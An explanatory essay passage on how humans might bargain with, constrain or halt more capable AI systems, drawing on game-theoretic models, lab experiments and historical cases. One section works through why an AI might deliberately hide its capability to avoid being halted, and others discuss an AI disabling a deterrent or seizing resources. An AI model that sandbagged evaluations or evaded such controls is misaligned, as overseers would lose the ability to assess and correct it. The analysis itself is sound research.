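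To keep AI systems from becoming too strong, Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to the rights. An AI couldn't buy weapons or invest in political influence, and it could improve its own capabilities only under human oversight. The law might also forbid it from getting better at the tasks humans still do best. It might have to keep records of how it used its computing power and give regulators copies of its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. An AI that owned property would have something to lose, so the courts could fine it or bar it from some markets. Penalties would depend on how much a violation helped the AI gain power, since the violation might cause no immediate harm.

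These duties would make a dangerous shift in power less likely, but they would apply only to the AI systems. A company could still train a more capable successor, or teach its next model the tasks that only humans had been able to do. Salib and Goldstein also suggest making humans more capable, since peace depends on the difference in capability between the two sides.

### When humans halt too early

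Mohseni uses a two-period model of the choice between halting and continuing. If humans halt after the first period, both sides keep the payoffs they already have. If they continue, they make a new deal with a more capable AI, which may be more independent and have more bargaining power. Humans halt if they expect the new deal to be worse for them than the current one. Mohseni calls a halt inefficient if some other division in the second period would have left both sides at least as well off as halting, and one side better off.

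In Mohseni's numerical example, the AI's capability rises from 2 to 100. The table shows how often humans halt inefficiently across many combinations of the later AI's independence and bargaining power.

| AI's alignment α in both periods | Cases with an inefficient halt |
|---|---|
| 0 | 65% |
| 0.8 | 86% |
| 0.99 | 43% |
| 0.998 or more | None |

These percentages depend on the example and aren't forecasts. But they show that a moderately aligned AI can give humans more reason to halt than one that doesn't care about them. With α = 0.8, the first AI is so generous that humans get all the resources, for a payoff of 0.95. The later AI has the same values, but resources are worth far more to it, so it often leaves humans with a lower payoff.

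Halting wastes a lot in this case. Humans would need only 0.3 of the resources in the second period to match their payoff from halting, because AI would have made resources more productive. The AI could then produce 70 with the rest, whereas it produces nothing for its own goal after a halt. If the AI could commit in the first period to leaving humans 0.3, both sides would prefer to continue.

Mohseni assumes that humans can halt as one party and know what the next deal will be. Real governments and companies disagree, and some might continue after others stopped. If a country expected its rivals to continue, it might lose its share of the gains by halting alone and do little to slow the shift in power.

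### Why capable AI systems might hide their capability

A rule for halting also requires humans to know how capable the AI is. Mohseni shows that if humans halt any AI they find highly capable, an AI that values continuing has a reason to appear less capable than it is.

Suppose a capable AI values continuing at 100 and being halted at 0, and hiding its capability lowers its total by 10 whether or not it is caught. If evaluators detect 40% of attempts, the AI gains an average of 50 by hiding (60 minus 10) and nothing by being honest. Hiding stops being worthwhile only when evaluators detect at least 90% of attempts.

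An aligned AI has this incentive too, because it would also be halted if it revealed its capability. It might also hide because it expected to help people by continuing. In Mohseni's model, capable AI systems of every alignment type therefore hide their capability, so hiding doesn't indicate whether a system is misaligned.

Humans can still gain by letting apparently weak systems continue, even if some are hiding their capabilities. Suppose that letting a weak system continue gains humans 10, letting a capable one continue loses them 20 on average, and halting either yields 0. If one system in five is capable and evaluations are honest, humans halt the capable ones and average 8 per system. If capable systems hide their capabilities and evaluators detect 40% of them, the average falls to 5.6, which is still better than halting everything. If more than about 45% of systems were capable, humans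 would do better to halt even those that appeared weak.

The result assumes that an AI cares about being allowed to continue and understands what the evaluation is for. Mohseni cites experiments in which researchers got language models to underperform deliberately on capability tests. These experiments show that models can do this, but not that they would choose to do it in order to be allowed to continue.

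Mohseni concludes that humans shouldn't base the decision to halt on capability alone. If they could also measure alignment, and let capable systems continue when they found them aligned, those systems would have a reason to be open. Humans could also reward honesty. In the example, a capable AI would reveal itself if doing so earned it something worth more than 50, such as computing time for its own projects. Humans would then have the commitment problem, because the AI would have to trust them to deliver the reward after they had halted it.

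Hidden capability also makes the duties Salib and Goldstein propose harder to enforce. Regulators could punish an AI for secretly improving itself only if they detected the improvement, and an AI that expected severe penalties for becoming too capable would have more reason to hide its progress.

### Bargains made early

If a stronger AI can't make a believable promise, humans might do better to bind it while they can still halt it, which is why Mohseni recommends doing so. An agreement made later would reflect the AI's greater bargaining power, so it might protect humans only at the low level they had reached by then.

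Bargaining early improves the terms, but it doesn't make the AI keep them. In the first example, breaking its promise to give humans 30 would gain the AI 20 in every later period. Suppose a court would fine it 50 for each breach. The AI would keep its promise if the court always enforced the fine, but not if the chance of enforcement fell below 40%, because the expected fine would then be less than 20. As Mohseni points out, the AI may eventually be able to outthink whoever is supposed to enforce the agreement.

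Larger penalties could offset a lower chance of enforcement, but only if the AI couldn't avoid them. Salib and Goldstein mention a "dead hand" system that would automatically destroy resources valuable to the AI if it took over. Such a system could work even if humans lost the fight. But the AI would have a strong reason to disable it first, and a false alarm could destroy things humans also needed.

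In Mohseni's model, penalties count towards human leverage because they make conflict worse for the AI. A fine would therefore have to grow with the AI's output to keep protecting humans, and the enforcer would have to become stronger too.

### Who would enforce the law?

The economist Robin Hanson, whom Mohseni discusses, argues that it matters more for humans and AI to accept the same law than to share values. Humans could then live on income from what they own, much as retired people do, even if nobody needed their work.

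Salib and Goldstein are less confident that law would be enough. They think law can guide the judges, police and companies that would otherwise carry out an attack on AI systems, and help both sides expect peace. But they agree with Mohseni that the rights they propose will do little good if humans run out of useful things to offer.

After that, laws protecting humans would need an enforcer strong enough to restrain the AI. Mohseni considers whether another AI could do this, but then humans would depend on how much that AI cares about them. Mohseni also considers a constraint built into the AI itself, and counts this as a form of alignment.

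Another AI that didn't care about humans might still enforce the law if it wanted the same protection for itself, as in Barnett's argument about norms. But AI systems could tell human property from their own, so they might protect only their own and join in seizing what belongs to humans.

A built-in constraint could also be narrower than full alignment. An AI that always kept its promises wouldn't have to value human welfare, because humans could secure what they needed in an early contract. Training an AI to keep promises might be easier than training it to care about everything humans value. But developers would have to know that the AI would keep a promise even when it could gain enormously by breaking it, and that it wouldn't interpret the contract in a way that left humans with little. They would also need its successors to inherit the constraint.

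The same problem arises between people if AI remains a tool. A company might promise today to share its AI profits with the public. If it later stopped needing workers or customers, the promise would hold only if a government could still tax the company, seize its data centres or shut them down.

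## What do experiments and history show about bargaining with a stronger party?

Researchers have tested parts of the theory on people in laboratories, and history contains many cases in which a strong group could either buy from a weaker one or rob it. This evidence can show whether people behave as the models assume, but the stronger side was human in every case, because nobody has yet seen humans bargain with an AI that could take everything they have.

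### When one side can walk out

The 1989 experiment by Binmore and colleagues supported the outside option principle, under which an outside option affects the deal only if it is worth more than what the player would get in the deal without it. Kahn and Murnighan's later study, *A General Experiment on Bargaining in Demand Games with Outside Options* (1993), varied in combination how costly delay was, whether a player had an outside option, how likely the talks were to end, and who moved first. Its results largely refuted the game-theoretic predictions, and players often wasted part of what they could have shared. Players without an outside option demanded more than the theory predicted, and players who had one seemed to expect this. Still, behaviour tended to differ more between two set-ups when the theory predicted a larger difference, so the theory was better at predicting what would help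 a player than how much the player would get.

Excessive demands are most dangerous when the other side has a good outside option. In *Hard Bargains and Lost Opportunities*, Binmore, Proulx and colleagues (1995) studied a game in which one player claims a share of a cake and, at the same time, the other either makes her own claim or leaves with a fixed payment. If she leaves, the first player gets nothing. If she stays and the claims fit within the cake, each player gets their claim plus half of anything left over. If the claims exceed the cake, both get nothing.

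Suppose the cake is worth 100 and the exit payment is 70. The first player has to claim less than 30 to give the other a reason to stay. If he claims 40 and she expects this, she leaves with 70, he gets nothing, and together they get 30 less than if she had stayed. In the experiment, players usually stayed when the exit payment was small but often left when it was large. The researchers attribute this to trial and error, through which people learn to fight for a large share more effectively than they learn to keep the other player in the game.

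Humans would be in the first player's position if an AI could seize 90 out of 100. They would have to ask for less than 10, which would feel very unfair to most people, and they would lose everything if they asked for too much. If the seizure were permanent, they couldn't learn from the mistake and try again, as students in a laboratory can after a failed round. On the other hand, the first player in this game can't lower his claim after seeing that the other wants to leave. Humans might be able to, unless the AI acted too quickly.

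People are also drawn to equal splits. When they bargain freely, some pairs divide the money equally even though one of them would have received more without a deal. In experiments with take-it-or-leave-it offers, players demand more as their payoff without a deal rises, but only gradually. They also reject more offers when their alternatives are very unequal. A weak player can therefore do better against another person than the theory predicts. An AI might have learned the same habit from human writing, but would have no selfish reason to keep it.

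### Taking what someone else has earned

Humans who are certain to lose a fight would often do better to surrender, and an AI that expects them to surrender has little reason to leave them anything. Whether people actually surrender depends partly on anger. Bosman and van Winden tested this with 78 people, almost all of them students at the University of Amsterdam, in *The Behavioral Impact of Emotions in a Power-to-Take Game* (2000), which they later published as *Emotional Hazard in a Power-to-take Experiment* (2002).

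Each participant first worked on a computer task for half an hour and earned up to 15 guilders, or about $7.50. The researchers then formed pairs and randomly assigned one member of each to be the taker and the other to be the victim. The taker announced what percentage of the victim's earnings he would take. The victim could then destroy any part of her earnings before he took his percentage of the rest. She could not destroy any of his earnings, and they played only once.

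The average claim was 58.5%, and the most common was 70%. A taker who expected the victim to care only about money would have claimed 99%, because such a victim would destroy nothing unless the taker claimed everything. Eight of the 39 victims destroyed earnings, and seven of them destroyed all or almost all of what they had earned. The table groups the pairs by the size of the claim.

| Taker's claim | Pairs | Victims who destroyed earnings | Taker's average gain, as a share of the victim's earnings |
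|---|---|---|---|
| 0–50% | 13 | 0 | 30% |
| 60–67% | 7 | 0 | 65% |
| 70% | 11 | 3 | 55% |
| 75–100% | 8 | 5 | 31% |

The groups are small, but takers who claimed about two thirds did best, and those who claimed more than 70% did about as well as those who claimed half or less. Revenge also costs the victim less as the taker claims more. If he claims 70%, destroying 10 guilders costs her 3 and him 7. If he claims 90%, it costs her 1 and him 9.

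The takers seem to have held back mainly out of caution. They typically said they wanted to earn as much as possible and avoided extreme claims because they expected victims to destroy their earnings. A well-known economic model of people's dislike of inequality predicts that 40% of takers would take nothing, but only three of the 39 did.

Victims who destroyed their earnings reported much more irritation and contempt than those who didn't. Among the 22 victims who said what they had expected, only those who had expected a lower claim destroyed anything. This suggests that an AI might meet less resistance if it took a little more each year, because people would come to expect the increases.

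The experiment supports the idea that a stronger party has to consider resistance even when resisting is irrational. Most victims gave in, but a minority who resist might be enough to protect a whole population. If one in five power station workers would wreck the equipment before an AI seized it, the AI could lose much more than a fifth of the stations, because one worker can disable a station that employs hundreds.

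But the stakes were small. A victim who had earned 15 guilders and faced a claim of 70% gave up 4.5 guilders, a little over $2, to punish the taker. People might not give up their homes or their lives as readily. In a later version of the experiment, victims destroyed money less often, and destroyed less of it, when they had earned it than when the experimenters had given it to them. People who have spent their lives building something may be especially reluctant to destroy it.

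The takers also couldn't seize the money before the victim acted or punish her afterwards, whereas a strong AI might do both. It is also unclear whether an AI would provoke the same anger. Bosman and van Winden describe a 1995 experiment by Blount in which people rejected low offers less often when a computer had picked the offer at random than when a person had chosen it. An AI that deliberately demanded 90% would be making a choice, as the person did, but people might still react as they would to a flood or a drought.

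### Bargaining with someone labelled as AI

People treat AI differently when dividing money in a group. *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026) analysed the choices of 2,234 people in the United States who bargained online in groups of three. In each round, a group had two minutes to divide 12 points, and any two players could make a deal and leave the third with nothing. The groups played ten rounds, and each player received a bonus based on one randomly chosen round.

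The screen labelled each opponent as Human or AI, but all the players were human, and none of them knew their own label. Any difference in treatment therefore came from the label, not from how well an AI bargained. The table shows the results for groups that contained both labels.

| | Labelled Human | Labelled AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average earnings per round | £0.879 | £0.725 |
| Share of rounds in which the player was part of the deal | 88.2% | 83.5% |
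| Average earnings when part of the deal | £0.996 | £0.873 |

Players labelled AI earned about 18% less than players labelled Human. The difference began with the opening offers. When players labelled Human faced one opponent of each kind, they offered 3.33 points to the Human and 2.39 to the AI. Players labelled AI made similar offers, 3.23 to the Human and 2.58 to the AI. About 71% of the earnings gap came from players labelled AI getting worse terms in the deals they joined, and the rest came from their being left out of deals. Even when all three players agreed to a deal, those labelled AI got less.

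The gap was almost twice as large in groups with two Humans and one AI as in groups with one Human and two AIs. It didn't clearly shrink over the ten rounds, so it wasn't just early suspicion that faded as players learned their partners were ordinary bargainers. But the study can't show whether people offered less because they thought an AI would accept less or because they thought it deserved less.

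Bargaining models predict the same payoff for players in the same position, but this experiment shows that a label alone can change what they get. Such discrimination costs a weak player some money, but it could start a conflict with an AI that has a strong outside option. Suppose an AI could seize 70 out of 100. Humans might be willing to offer 75 to a person in that position, but if they offered the AI a fifth less, or 60, it would do better to seize the 70.

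The result also matters for people who let an AI agent bargain for them, as surrogate goals would require. The gap was £0.148 in groups told that the AI players were acting on behalf of a human and £0.160 in groups told that the AI was acting independently. These results don't rule out a modest difference, but they provide little evidence that people treat an AI better when a human will receive its earnings. So a person who used an agent to deal with a stronger AI might get worse terms from other people if the same agent also dealt with them.

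However, the players labelled AI had no more power than anyone else. People might become more generous or more hostile towards an AI that could take everything. Godazgar and colleagues also note that real AI agents may bargain differently from people and that responses to AI vary between countries.

### Buying and seizing land in North America

The settlers in North America wanted land that Native Americans held, so they are a better comparison for an AI that wants land and energy than for one that wants human labour. *Raid or Trade?* (Anderson and McChesney, 1994) uses an economic model to explain when the settlers bought land and when they took it by force.

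In the model, the choice between fighting and negotiating depends on how difficult one is compared with the other, according to The American Conservative. If one side gets better weapons, fighting becomes easier and violence more likely. If a tribe's land rights are clear and other tribes recognise them, negotiation becomes easier and a purchase more likely.

In each decade from 1790 to 1840, the United States and Native Americans signed far more treaties than they fought battles, according to the journalist John Tierney's summary of Anderson and McChesney's work, quoted in Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio*. Over the next three decades, battles outnumbered treaties. After the army expanded during the Civil War, the number of battles soared and the treaties stopped. A summary by the International Center for Law & Economics dates the end of the mostly peaceful period slightly earlier, to about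 1830. An article from the Independent Institute puts the total paid for Native American land by the twentieth century at about $800 million.

Tierney's summary attributes much of the change to the standing army that the United States created during the Mexican War of the 1840s. Before then, settlers who wanted land usually had to fight for it themselves or rely on a local militia, so they had good reason to seek a peaceful solution. Afterwards, they could lobby Washington to send soldiers. Military leaders wanted a reason to maintain a large force, and officers needed battles to win promotion.

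Suppose a piece of land is worth 100 to settlers, who could seize it at a cost of 40. Negotiating a treaty costs them 10, so they will pay up to 30 for the land. If the army does the fighting and the settlers' cost of war falls to 5, they will prefer war even if the tribe would give up the land for nothing, because negotiating would cost them 10. The war may still cost 40 in total, but soldiers and taxpayers bear most of it.

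In Fearon's model, some settlement is always better for both sides than fighting. No such settlement exists in this example because negotiation is costly and because the people who want the war don't pay for most of it. Both conditions could arise with AI. If a company's AI systems seized resources and the public bore most of the damage, the company might have no reason to settle. An AI that had already built machines capable of seizing land might also find it cheaper to use them than to negotiate with thousands of landowners.

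The example also shows why counting treaties and battles can be misleading. If the settlers' cost of fighting fell from 40 to 20, they would still prefer to buy, but the most they would pay would fall from 30 to 10. The number of treaties might stay the same while the terms got much worse. In *The elasticity of force*, Wood (1992) found evidence of this in US treaties with Native American tribes and concluded that the government used its superior military strength to lower the prices it paid. Anderson and McChesney's model leaves out the violence and coercion that came before the negotiations, which *Settler colonialism coercion and activism* (2020) examines.

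Some tribes didn't receive even a low price. The International Center for Law & Economics notes that tribes at first often seemed inclined to give up their claims when settlers moved in. Such a surrender would count as peaceful in a record of battles, but it resembles the case in which the weaker side gives up everything because fighting would be worse.

The general pattern had at least one long exception. The Acadians, French settlers around the Bay of Fundy, lived peacefully alongside their Mi'kmaw neighbours for more than a century. They farmed mostly salt marsh that they had drained, so they competed less for land than settlers elsewhere did. The peace ended in 1755, when the British army and navy began deporting most of the Acadians. An AI that got its energy and materials from places humans don't use might similarly coexist with them, though another AI could still disrupt the arrangement.

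Anderson and McChesney's explanation fits the timing of the change, but the settler population was also growing and the frontier was moving west, which would have increased the number of disputes even if the cost of fighting had stayed the same. The case therefore gives reasonable support to the claim that a stronger side fights more when fighting gets cheaper, but it doesn't show how much of the violence was due to cost.

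An AI would differ from the settlers in ways that could be better or worse for humans. The settlers needed farmland, while an AI might be able to get what it needs from deserts or space. But the settlers took decades to gain their military advantage, and an AI might gain one much faster. Many settlers also stood to lose the fur trade if they fought, whereas an AI that could do all human work would have no similar reason to keep the peace.

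### Trading with raiders on credit

In a 2007 study, the economist Peter Leeson described how some producers in late precolonial west central Africa were paid even though they lived within reach of bandits strong enough to rob them. Thompson's credit model is based on this study. In the model, people keep little worth stealing and produce more only if the stronger side pays in advance.

Suppose a village's stores are worth 3 to a group of raiders, and a raid costs them 2. They gain 1 by raiding. If they instead advance cloth worth 5 in return for goods worth 12 to them, they gain 7. Until the village delivers, the raiders also have a reason to keep it safe, because dead or ruined villagers can't repay them. The raiders' strength also helps them lend to people they hardly know, because they can punish anyone who doesn't repay.

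This case suggests that people can sometimes protect themselves by withholding what they haven't yet produced, even when no government can protect them. But the protection depends on raiders being unable to profit from seizing the producers themselves. Raiders had profited that way in west central Africa, which was one of the main sources of captives for the Atlantic slave trade.

An AI might also be able to supervise people constantly, which travelling raiders can't do. It could then find hidden stores and notice when people were working less than they could. Thompson acknowledges that the strong have often preyed on the weak, citing Viking raids on coastal Europe and the tribute that feudal lords extracted from their serfs. The lords didn't need to pay in advance, because they controlled the land and the serfs couldn't easily leave.

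Thompson argues that the worst outcome requires three conditions together: humans can't punish the AI, they can't escape from it, and the AI is too impatient to care about what they could produce later. But the west central African raiders and the feudal lords wanted goods that they couldn't produce as cheaply without their victims. As in the earlier tax example, an AI's patience no longer protects people once it can produce everything itself.

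### What happened when horses were no longer needed

Working horses in the United States lost their usefulness in this way. In the nineteenth century, railways at first created more work for horses, because goods still had to get to and from the stations. Then tractors and trucks took over their work on farms and roads, and the number of working horses fell steeply, as it did in Europe.

A horse that pulls loads worth $150 a year is worth keeping if its feed and stabling cost $100. Once a truck can pull the same loads for $60, nobody will pay more than $60 for the horse's work. Its owner then loses $40 a year by keeping it, which is reason enough to stop breeding horses, even without any hostility towards them. The horse is as strong as before and the work still needs doing, but the alternative is now cheaper.

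This tests the assumption that a weaker party loses its protection when the stronger one stops needing it. Mohseni cites biological research showing that mutualisms between species often break down for the same reason. The railway period also suggests that we shouldn't take much comfort from evidence that AI is currently making human workers more valuable, because a technology can increase demand for workers while it does only part of a job and then replace them once it can do the rest.

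The comparison with horses has important limits because people can own shares in AI companies and live on the income, while horses never owned the land they worked or the trucks that replaced them. People can also vote, form unions, destroy equipment and stop developing the technology before it replaces them. Horses could do none of this, so their protection depended almost entirely on the value of their work and the kindness of their owners. Humans would be in the same position only if they lost their property and political power as well as their jobs.

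People still keep horses for riding, racing and company, and some of these horses probably live better than those that once pulled coal carts. Mohseni distinguishes exchange mutualism, which would benefit both sides even if the AI didn't care about humans, from care mutualism, which requires the AI to care. A pet horse depends on its owner caring about it. The owner may treat it very well, but people decide how many horses there are and which ones may breed.

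Mitochondria and their host cells are another example of a lasting relationship between very unequal partners. Mitochondria supply most of a cell's energy and descend from bacteria that once lived independently. Most of their genes have since moved into the host cell's nucleus, which gave the host control over the mitochondria. They are still needed, unlike working horses, but they can no longer live on their own.
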